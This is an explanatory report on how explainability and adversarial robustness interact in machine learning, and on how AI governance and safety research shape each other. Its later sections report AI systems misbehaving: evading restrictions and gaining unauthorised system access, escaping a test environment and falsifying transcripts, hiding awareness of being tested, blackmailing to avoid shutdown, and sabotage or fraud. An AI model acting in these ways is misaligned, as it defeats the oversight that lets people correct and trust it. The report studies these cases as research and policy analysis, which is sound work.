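To flip the answer, someone has to move the total to the other side of zero. The shortest way is to change the pixels in proportion to their weights, because a change of length d then moves the total by d × ‖z‖, the most that any change of that length can achieve. The smallest change that reaches the boundary therefore has length |⟨x, z⟩| ÷ ‖z‖. The saliency map of a linear classifier is simply its weights, since brightening a pixel by one unit raises the total by that pixel's weight. Putting z in place of g makes the alignment α equal to the robustness ρ:

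$$\rho(x)=\frac{|\langle x,z\rangle|}{\lVert z\rVert}=\alpha(x)$$

For example, a picture with two pixels of brightness 3 and 4 can be written as x = (3, 4). A classifier with weights (1, 0) ignores the second pixel. Its weighted total is 3 and its weights have length 1, so robustness and alignment are both 3. An attacker can reach the boundary by darkening the first pixel from 3 to 0. With weights (0.6, 0.8), the total is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 and the length is still 1, so robustness and alignment are both 5. This weight map has the same pattern as the picture, and an attacker would have to erase the whole picture to reach the boundary.

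Alignment and robustness no longer match when the classifier adds a fixed number, called an offset, to the total. An offset of −4 lowers the second classifier's total from 5 to 1, so its robustness falls to 1. The offset doesn't affect how the total responds to the pixels, so the saliency map is still (0.6, 0.8) and the alignment stays at 5. An offset of +4 would raise the first classifier's robustness to 7 without improving its map, so a clear map is neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust model.

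| Weights | Offset | Robustness | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | −4 | 1 | 5 |
| (1, 0) | +4 | 7 | 3 |

Real image networks contain many offsets and are not linear, so Etmann and colleagues tested how well the relationship holds in practice. They trained 16 models on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and adapted an existing ImageNet model seven times, varying how heavily they penalised each model for sensitivity to small changes. They then attacked each model on 1,000 pictures. On ImageNet, median alignment rose steadily with median robustness. On MNIST, it rose and then levelled off at about the point where offsets began to make up a large part of the scores.

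Across individual pictures, alignment and robustness correlated closely on MNIST but showed no visible correlation on ImageNet. Clearer maps could hint that one ImageNet model is more robust than another, but a single map doesn't show how easily an attacker could change the model's answer for that picture. People affected by a decision usually see only the explanation of their own case, so the average relationship doesn't help them much.

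Etmann and colleagues also warn against equating alignment with interpretability. For example, a model might recognise a 3 because the left side is blank where an 8 would have ink. A map that highlights the blank area explains this well, but its pixels have a value of zero, so they add nothing to ⟨x, g⟩ and highlighting them lowers the alignment.

Networks can produce clear maps without adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found similar effects with randomised smoothing. They repeatedly altered a picture in the direction that most increased its score for a different class. With an ordinary network the picture only became grainy, but with a smoothed network it began to resemble the new class. Researchers call gradients with this property perceptually aligned. The resemblance was imperfect. When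 they generated pictures from random starting points, one "solar dish" consisted of several overlapping dishes. They also judged the pictures by eye, so the result is hard to compare across models.

### Can better explanations make a model robust?

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the relationship in the other direction. Without using adversarial examples, they trained a model to give correct answers and to have gradients that pointed the same way as a set of target gradients. Their best targets came from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Each target was the difference between how the diffusion model would clean up a noisy picture when given the class and when not given it. The table gives their results for one network on CIFAR-10 under two attacks, one that limits the total length of the change to an image and one that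 limits the change to each colour value.

| Training | Ordinary pictures | Attack with limited total change | Attack with limited change per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradients aimed at one example picture per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Gradients taken from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial training against limited total change | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |

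Aligned gradients clearly made the model more robust, but they also reduced its accuracy on ordinary pictures by 15 percentage points, more than twice the loss from adversarial training. The second row is surprising because pointing every gradient towards one arbitrary picture of a frog or a lorry is a very crude explanation, yet it produced most of the benefit. Perhaps a consistent direction matters more than whether a person could learn anything useful from the gradient.

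Combining the two kinds of training can also improve both accuracy and robustness. When Ganz and colleagues added their gradient target to a version of adversarial training, accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6% on ordinary pictures and from 43.5% to 45.8% under the attack the model had trained against.

### Realistic and unrealistic changes

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers an explanation of why robustness and clear gradients go together. It starts from the fact that most combinations of pixels look like static. Realistic pictures form a small part of all possible pictures, and mathematicians describe this part as a manifold. Some changes keep a picture on the manifold, such as giving a bird a slightly longer beak, while others move it off, such as spreading faint static over the whole picture.

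Suppose that in every realistic two-pixel picture the pixels are equally bright. A model that responds only to the first pixel has the gradient (1, 0). This is the sum of (0.5, 0.5), which changes both pixels equally and so keeps the picture realistic, and (0.5, −0.5), which makes it unrealistic. Each part accounts for half of the gradient's squared length. If someone adds a little random noise to the picture, half of the model's average squared response also comes from the unrealistic part of the noise.

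Srinivas and colleagues proved that these two shares are always equal when the noise is small. If a model ignores unrealistic changes, its gradient must therefore consist almost entirely of realistic ones, which people can recognise. The best possible classifier would respond only to the parts of a picture that distinguish the classes, such as the bird but not the branch behind it.

When the researchers gradually increased the strength of robust training, they found three regimes:

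| Regime | Response to unrealistic changes | Response to realistic changes | Accuracy | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Strong | Strong | High | Noisy |
| "Bayes-aligned" robustness | Weak | Strong | High | Clearest |
| Excessive robustness | Weak | Weak | Falls sharply | Less clear |

The middle regime is named after the Bayes optimal classifier, the best one possible for the data. Three methods of robust training on CIFAR-10 showed a similar pattern. Srinivas and colleagues had no optimal classifier to compare with, so they measured how closely the gradients resembled those of an image generator. They could not prove that robust training has to produce this pattern, but their account explains why a model can be too robust. A loan model whose output barely changes when an applicant's debts double would be hard to game, but it would also ignore real debts, and explanations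 of its decisions would have little to do with the applicant's finances.

The same account suggests that loan models benefit less. Gradients become easier to read partly because they leave out irrelevant parts of the input, such as the branch. If every part of the input is informative, even the best classifier's gradient may highlight everything. A lender that has already chosen twenty relevant facts may be close to that situation.

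### Looking inside the network

Interpretability may have its own connection with robustness. Neural networks can store more features than they have neurons by representing features as overlapping combinations of neurons, which researchers call superposition. This makes a network hard to interpret because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that superposition, which makes a network hard to interpret, also makes it easy to fool. In superposition, features share neurons, so activating one slightly activates others. Normally few features are active at once, so the interference is small and the network can suppress it. But an attacker can activate many features together. If a target feature has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 50 others, raising one of them by 0.2 adds only 0.02 to the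 target, but raising all 50 adds 1.

The researchers tested the idea on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 neurons. Such networks use more superposition when each feature appears rarely, so the researchers could control the amount. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped once at an intermediate level. Adversarial training also reduced superposition, so each property affected the other in these networks.

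The evidence from real networks covers only the effect of robustness on superposition. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on image models with different levels of adversarial training. These autoencoders are separate networks that try to break a model's internal activity into individual features. They reconstructed the activity of more robust models more accurately, which suggests that those models used less superposition. A strong attack also increased the average number of active features in the final layer from 126 to 351, as the theory predicts. But nobody has a way to change superposition directly in a real network, so the experiments can't show whether reducing it would make a network robust.

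Gorton and Lewis think it possible that superposition, which lets a small network do some of the work of a much larger one, is the main cause of adversarial examples. If so, a provider that removed superposition would get a model that is easier to understand and harder to fool, but would probably need a bigger network for the same performance.

### Are interpretable models more robust?

Engineers can build an interpretable model and test whether it is robust, rather than making an opaque model robust and hoping for clearer explanations. Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025), in *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, tested models that estimate how people will rate the emotions in film music. The interpretable model estimates seven qualities that musicians recognise, such as melodiousness and dissonance, then combines them with simple weights. The other two are black-box models that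 estimate the emotion ratings directly from the sound. One of these has the same structure as the interpretable model, but its middle layer was not trained to represent the seven qualities.

Under attack, the interpretable model's errors grew much less than those of either black box, and about as little as those of adversarially trained models. The more robust models again performed somewhat worse under ordinary conditions. The interpretable model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.67 with people's ratings, compared with 0.73 and 0.70 for the black boxes. The adversarially trained models had correlations of 0.67 and 0.66, and took more computing to train than the interpretable model.

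It is less clear that interpretability made the model more stable. The interpretable model learned the seven qualities from a dataset of 5,000 excerpts, while the black boxes trained only on the 360 excerpts in the soundtrack data. The extra examples, or having a second task to learn, might have made it more stable even if the seven qualities had not been meaningful to people. A fairer comparison would give the black boxes the same amount of extra data. Hoedt and colleagues also point out that they tested only one interpretable model on one task.

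An interpretable loan model can make one kind of attack easier. If applicants know that a scorecard deducts 40 points for having a single large debt, they don't need to search for a weakness. But the bank's staff can find the weakness just as quickly and change the rule.

### When explanations become less reliable

*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) makes the case that explainability and robustness conflict. It reviews five aims (fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and the measurement of uncertainty) and gives examples, for each of the ten pairs, of either aim harming the other. Adversarial training often makes image models easier to interpret. In other kinds of data, however, the features that make a model robust may not match patterns that people perceive, so adversarial training can make the model's behaviour harder to explain and the explanations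 less faithful.

The two-pixel example suggests why results from pictures may not carry over to tables. Pixels all use the same scale, but a form contains euros, years and counts. Suppose that 3 and 4 are two entries on a form, and someone records the second in a smaller unit, so that 4 becomes 40 and its weight falls from 0.8 to 0.08. The total is still 5 and every decision stays the same, but the cosine similarity between the gradient and the input falls from 1, a perfect match, to about 0.2. In a table, therefore, a gradient that resembles the input is no sign of a good explanation. Engineers can put all the columns on a common scale, but the resemblance would then depend on the scale they chose.

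Explanations can also be fragile. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which imperceptible changes to a picture left the model's answer the same but dramatically altered the saliency map. Anyone who saw both maps would have reason to doubt them.

This can happen even when both explanations are faithful. Suppose a loan model estimates an applicant's risk of default once from her debt and once from her missed payments, and uses the higher estimate. Her debt gives 14.1% and her missed payments give 14.0%, so a gradient explanation attributes the risk entirely to debt. She then pays off a little debt, which lowers that estimate to 13.9%. Her overall risk has only fallen from 14.1% to 14.0%, and the bank still refuses her, but the gradient explanation now attributes the risk entirely to missed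 payments. It changes because the model switches abruptly between two rules. Smoothing the model would blend the rules near the switching point, so in this case a more robust model would also have more stable explanations. Even without smoothing, SHAP would probably divide the attribution more evenly, because it compares her with a whole population.

A stable explanation may still be wrong. Chen and colleagues note that a saliency map can stay the same under attack while pointing to a misleading part of the image. If a bank gives an applicant the same reason every time she asks, that reason may still not reflect how the model made its decision, so the bank has to test consistency and faithfulness separately. Researchers have also shown that some explanation tools can be made to give innocent-looking reasons for a model that relies on something else.

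Chen and colleagues tried to train models for robustness and good explanations together. Their method penalises a model if an attack changes its answer or its saliency map, and also if the map highlights the wrong areas. To avoid paying experts to mark the right areas, they used a greyscale copy of each picture as a rough guide. They compared the method with seven others on eight image datasets. On one set of wildlife photographs, it classified 42.4% correctly under attack, while none of the others reached 4%. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs was 78.7%, within a point of the best, and training took only 16% longer.

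The explanations improved less consistently. Removing the highlighted areas from the same photographs reduced the model's confidence more than with any other method, so those areas mattered to its answers. But when the model was given only the highlighted areas, it lost far more confidence than an ordinary model did (52 points against 15), so the maps had left out much of what it used. The greyscale guide may partly explain this, since a bright patch of sky would count as important. The tests used standard attacks, and an attack designed for this method might do more damage.

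### Costs in accuracy, fairness and privacy

Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023) report in *Implementing Responsible AI* that robust training can increase accuracy when the training set is small, because it stops a model from memorising accidental details, but usually reduces accuracy when the set is larger. Results from Ganz and colleagues fit this explanation. When they trained a vision transformer, a type of network that needs a lot of data, on the fairly small CIFAR-10 dataset, aligned gradients raised its accuracy on ordinary pictures from 80.5% to 85.8%.

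An average can also hide unequal effects. According to Cresswell, adversarial training tends to widen differences in accuracy between classes. Giving more weight to an under-represented group can make a model fairer, but may move members of that group closer to the decision boundary, where smaller changes to the input can change the model's decision about them. Explanations can also be less faithful for some groups than for others. For example, a bank's explanations could be right for 90% of applicants overall, but for 94% of the majority and only 54% of a minority that makes up a tenth of applicants.

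Both properties can also endanger privacy. In a membership inference attack, an attacker uses a model's outputs to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Adversarial training can make a model depend more on individual records, and Cresswell cites a study in which all six defences against adversarial examples made such attacks more successful. Explanations also give attackers extra information.

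Protecting privacy can damage explanations. Engineers often protect privacy by adding noise during training, which can obscure the relationships an explanation is supposed to identify. If they add the noise to the explanations instead, someone who asks twice why their application was refused could get different reasons each time.

Cresswell deliberately looked for harmful interactions and rarely gives their size. The review shows that conflicts are easy to find, which is a good reason to test for them, but it doesn't show that most are serious. Sanderson and colleagues looked for benefits as well. Although their subtitle refers to tensions and trade-offs, their catalogue of ten interactions includes several that are positive or depend on the circumstances:

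| Interaction | Usual effect | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness | Mixed | Size of the training set, kind of robustness |
| Accuracy and fairness | Conflict | Fairness measures never improve accuracy in the studies cited |
| Accuracy and privacy | Usually a small conflict | Larger losses for under-represented groups |
| Accuracy and explainability | Often a conflict | Engineers can adjust the model's complexity |
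| Fairness and robustness | Mixed | Resistance to word substitutions can make text models fairer |
| Fairness and privacy | Usually a conflict | Special training methods reduce it |
| Fairness and transparency | Mostly positive | Disclosure can help people game the system |
| Privacy and robustness | Positive | One method can provide both |
| Transparency and explainability | Positive | The audience for the information |
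| Transparency with privacy and robustness | Often a conflict | Disclosure only to trusted parties |

The two reviews appear to disagree about privacy and robustness because they considered different methods. Cresswell paired adversarial training with a standard way of adding noise for privacy, and the two tend to undermine each other. Sanderson and colleagues cite methods designed from the start to provide both privacy and robustness. Whether two principles conflict can therefore depend on how engineers pursue them.

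The ten pairs in Sanderson and colleagues' catalogue do not include explainability and robustness, even though most frameworks contain both. Sanderson and colleagues chose pairs for which they found support in the literature, and much of the research on this pair concerns saliency maps for images. A developer who consulted the catalogue while working on a loan model would not learn that explainability and robustness might interact.

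### Who decides when principles conflict?

Imagine that the provider has trained two versions of the loan model and measured both:

| Measure | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 94% | 92% |
| Likely defaulters who could win approval by editing the form | 30% | 10% |
| Refusal letters that name the true main reason | 95% | 85% |

Version A is more accurate and easier to explain, while Version B is harder to game. The bank would bear most of the losses from gaming, and refused applicants would be harmed by being given wrong reasons. A framework that lists explainability and robustness without ranking them supports both choices equally, and the list doesn't show who should decide. Sanderson and colleagues warn that developers may settle such conflicts "haphazardly", by letting one principle dominate without weighing the risks and benefits.

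Cresswell recommends that developers, users and the people a system affects rank its aims before it is built. Engineers should then measure how each change affects every aim, not just the one they meant to improve, and use the ranking when they have to compromise. This is sensible, but ranking too early could lead a team to sacrifice something unnecessarily. In one experiment, Ganz and colleagues improved accuracy and robustness together, which a team that had already accepted a trade-off might never have tried. It may be better to agree on a minimum level for each aim first, then rank the aims once there are real options to compare.

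Consultation also doesn't settle whose ranking prevails if applicants put accurate reasons first and the bank puts resistance to gaming first, as they may. The law decides part of this. If the GDPR's right to an explanation applies, the bank would struggle to defend Version B's wrong letters by pointing to its robustness. Article 15 of the AI Act leaves more discretion, because it requires an "appropriate" level of both accuracy and robustness. If nobody is responsible for choosing the balance, the choice falls to the engineer who sets the strength of adversarial training, who may never see a refusal letter.

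## Where do governance and technical work strengthen each other?

Better methods would make it easier for engineers to balance explainability against robustness. Governments can pay for the research behind those methods and make companies publish results that outsiders can compare. Researchers, in turn, can make a vague principle testable, or find that nobody can yet do what a rule requires. A method that appeared after a policy might have appeared without it, so this cooperation is easy to overstate. Most of the current evidence comes from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

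### Public money for research

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. It paid eleven teams to build systems that could explain their outputs and another to study the psychology of explanation. In a 2021 retrospective, David Gunning and colleagues reported that people preferred systems that gave explanations, but that the explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help.

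DARPA's explainable AI programme clearly produced research, but ethics frameworks had little to do with it. The agency planned the programme in 2015, before most of the frameworks existed, because military staff had to judge when to trust a machine. Explainability research was already under way when the programme began, a year after the explanation method LIME came out.

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, adversarial robustness and ways to keep AI systems under control. The White House argued that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The plan included no budget, so it is better evidence of political demand for this research than of technical progress.

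Companies have also redirected their research for reasons other than government demands. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and turned to specific safety problems. Anthropic's team made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss problems. Anthropic also has more misbehaviour to investigate, and would probably fund this work even if no government asked for it.

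### Disclosure and comparison

A model card is a short document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups and under different conditions. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the format in 2018, and policymakers later adopted it. A system card is longer and also covers the safeguards around a model. A card for the loan model might report the share of defaulters the model identifies in a normal year and in a recession. A bank could use those figures to choose between two suppliers, but only if both reported the same measure.

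Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton created the Foundation Model Transparency Index to compare developers on a common scale. Its 100 indicators cover how a company builds a model, how the model works and how people use it. In the first edition in 2023, the highest scores among ten companies ranged from 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average rose by 21 points to 58 the following year, and the researchers suggested that the index, along with other pressure, had contributed to the increase.

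The next edition weakened that explanation. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score is only 40, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each. Part of the fall may reflect new indicators, which Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* describes as the first update since 2023. Even so, public rankings evidently didn't stop Meta's score dropping from 60 to 31. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not on industry-wide incentives.

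Customers may influence what developers disclose more than rankings do. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies selling only to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing how they built their models. Business customers can refuse to sign a contract without this information, though these companies may differ in other ways too. Five large developers in the same industry body ranked in the middle. The researchers think major companies try to avoid very low scores but have little reason to aim for high ones.

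Seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted reports on their models, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The researchers had to compile reports for the other six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek. The index measures disclosure, so IBM's score of 95 doesn't mean its model is more robust than Meta's.

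### What frontier developers must disclose

The December 2025 index came out a month before California's SB 53, the first American state law on frontier models, took effect. The next edition could give an early indication of whether compulsory disclosure works better than voluntary disclosure. The table compares SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act and the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The Code is voluntary, but it sets out a way to meet binding duties in the AI Act.

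| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Published July 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Coverage | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for developers earning over $500 million a year | The same thresholds |
| Safety framework | Sent to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary where managing the risk requires one | Published by large developers | Published by large developers |
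| Report on a new model | Sent to the AI Office, with a public summary on the same condition | Published | Published |
| Serious incidents | Reported to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Reported to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Reported to the state within 72 hours |

These rules concern harm on a very large scale. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that under the RAISE Act, a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must also contribute in a listed way, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. None of the three texts entitles a refused loan applicant to an explanation. The computing thresholds could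 also miss a capable model that was trained efficiently.

Large developers must register with New York by 1 January 2027. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A similar Illinois law, also starting in 2027, adds a requirement for outside audits.

Parts of the EU Code concern the company more than the model. Commitment 8 requires a provider to decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these duties and offers a detailed checklist. Clear responsibility could help when an engineer finds a serious flaw shortly before release, but it doesn't improve any test of the model.

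The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Under a transparency mandate, a developer can change its tests as models improve, and the public can still check whether it keeps its promises. The weakness is that developers choose much of what they promise. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published safety frameworks before California passed its law, so the law didn't cause the first ones, but it can make them harder to abandon. The fall in the transparency scores suggests that this is worthwhile.

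### Reports of failures

Engineers elsewhere can learn from a failure only if they hear about it. Bot Mutiny notes that the RAISE Act exempts incident reports from New York's public records law. One reason for secrecy is that a detailed report could help someone repeat an attack. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange the confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. That would help officials notice patterns across companies, but outside researchers would still depend on public accounts.

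In 2026, Anthropic voluntarily released some of the year's most detailed public accounts of unintended model actions. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, exploited a basic software flaw or worked around restrictions to reach data. Anthropic presents the report as part of an effort to publish more than its system cards and regular risk reports. It withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

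Anthropic assessed the real-world impact as minimal, so these cases would probably not count as critical safety incidents under the RAISE Act. The Act's definition covers, for example, a loss of control that injures someone. A company might still publish more because it expects stricter laws, but that would be hard to prove. A high legal threshold saves regulators from sorting through trivial reports, but they may not hear about near misses, which could reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt.

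An earlier group of incidents shows that disclosing a weakness does not ensure that it is fixed. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task. The company had already described both faults in system cards but had not removed them.

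### Evidence in release decisions

System cards also contain the evidence a company uses to decide on a release. In June 2026 Anthropic had a model whose cybersecurity abilities could cause serious damage if misused. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains how the company released the model in two versions. Fable is the version for general use, and a weaker model answers its queries on some sensitive topics. Anthropic tuned this safeguard to be cautious, so it catches some harmless requests, but it triggers in fewer than 5% of sessions. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers received Mythos, the same model with some safeguards lifted.

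The next release, in September, had even stronger cybersecurity abilities. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that release, the company widened its safety margin in response, so its filters would still block some legitimate work. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents had made it less certain. It released the model after finding no evidence of a critical way around Fable's safeguards. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) again gave the safeguards as the reason the company could offer the general version to everyone.

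In these cases, tests of what a model could do affected who got access and how strict the filters were, and real incidents affected the risk rating. Publication also lets outsiders object, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz does when he strongly disputes part of the company's case on autonomy risks in his review of the November card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Robustness tests of the safeguards themselves have improved too. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic built an automated system to do this, compared it with bounties run between April and September, and met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

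In this case, a technical gain followed a published goal, which makes it better evidence for the value of a framework than DARPA's programme or the transparency index. But Anthropic wrote the goal itself, already had a technical plan that it expected to work, and planned to judge success in its own report. The deadline may have led the company to give the work higher priority, or the company may have announced something it was going to build anyway.

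Interpretability has started to contribute to these assessments as well. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that Anthropic used before it released Claude Opus 4.6. It works in three steps:

1. One copy of the model translates activations, the lists of numbers that make up its internal state, into ordinary text.
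2. A second copy uses only that text to reconstruct the numbers.
3. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the text has to preserve information about the internal state.

In some cases, the text showed that Claude believed it was in a test but did not say so. If a model behaves well only in tests, it has a robustness problem, because its good results may not hold up in real use. The training does not directly reward faithful explanations, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

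Anthropic had encountered the same problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. When its researchers suppressed internal signals associated with being tested, misbehaviour became more common in some of the tests. The speaker in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on Google DeepMind's change of direction, says this work influenced his thinking. Results like these should reduce confidence in a good test score. It is harder to show that they changed a release decision, since Anthropic released both models.

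Interpretability can also be missing when people most need it. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched the two main reports on the incident, which total 142 pages, and found no mention of interpretability. The outside investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and judged that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of those they evaluated. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. A law requiring companies to report such incidents would be more useful if it also required them to preserve the model for investigators.

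Anthropic took a larger step at the end of November. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (AiSeek, 2026) describes a narrower change, a six-week delay to the first stage of the next model's training. More than 100 technical staff reportedly moved to safety and security work. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, so it is difficult to attribute it to any one test or rule.

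### How research can correct a rule

A principle such as honesty becomes easier to check when engineers know where a model is likely to violate it. Researchers at Anthropic search for categories of ordinary requests in which a model often breaks a stated principle. Fixed lists of test questions are usually too short to reveal rare failures, and automated attacks often find strange inputs that hardly anyone would type. The researchers might find that a model is frank about business plans but flatters people who share their poems. Engineers could then measure how often this happens and whether a change in training helps.

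Anthropic also tests for conflicts within a set of principles. For example, when a company asks for advice on charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, business effectiveness and social equity can support different answers. If the document that sets out the principles doesn't settle such conflicts, models receive inconsistent training signals and resolve them in different ways. Ethics frameworks also leave such conflicts unsettled, but there is no comparable training experiment to show how an organization such as a bank would resolve them.

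Research can also show that a rule requires too much. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the AI Act's oversight duties are poorly suited to AI agents, because companies build agents to run largely without people. They also find that the Act contains relatively little on the misuse of agents, whereas the Code of Practice requires extensive measures against it. Lawmakers don't necessarily respond to such findings. Researchers criticized Article 15, but the 2026 amendment did not change its wording.

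Some researchers design experiments with policymakers in mind. In 2025 Anthropic placed models in a fictional company and gave them information showing that they were about to be shut down and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Models from several developers tried to blackmail him. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers". A vivid result can draw attention to a neglected risk, but the scenario was artificial, so its blackmail rate is a poor guide to how often models would blackmail people in real companies.

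### Training a model on its principles

The blackmail experiment also became a test of whether written principles can improve a model directly. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for Claude. *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026) discusses how the company uses the roughly 20,000-word document in training, both to produce examples for the model to imitate and to decide which behaviour to reward. Engineers can train a model on this document and measure what happens, whereas the EU's ethics guidelines can affect a model only if people act on them.

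Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, did this with older Claude models, using three fictional situations that tempted a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour after different kinds of extra training. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
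|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples that also include ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% or less |

Thousands of examples of the right action helped only a little, even though they closely resembled the test. Adding the reasons for the action helped much more. The advice conversations were the most efficient, even though the AI in them only advised a person facing the dilemma. Claude drafted each answer in these conversations, then revised it to fit the relevant section of the constitution. Without this revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The constitution may have made the difference, but a second draft could also have improved the answers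 in other ways.

In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit lasted through reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from rewards. Kutasov and colleagues concede that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked, even if they did not follow this constitution.

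Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Model Spec Midtraining* that the content of such a document matters. They trained models on texts discussing different sets of principles, then gave them identical training in good behaviour. Models trained on different texts could end up with different values, and because the later training was the same, the texts must have caused the difference. This is much clearer causal evidence than exists for any government framework, although it concerns documents for training models rather than regulating companies.

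A model that acts in line with the principles in training may not do so in use, which is a robustness problem in the same sense as for the loan model. Almost all of Anthropic's training of Claude 4 against harmful behaviour consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, but the blackmail test let it act on its own with tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that the model relied on what it had learned from text used earlier in its training, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one test, misbehaviour was considerably more common when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

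Training directly on the test can hide this problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations similar to the blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those in its training, it still misbehaved much more often than later models trained on more varied material.

Later models still have this problem. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes frontier models from several developers that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring AI and coached whistleblowers. In December, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May experiments, in which some kinds of training generalized better than others, mostly in small and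 medium-sized models.

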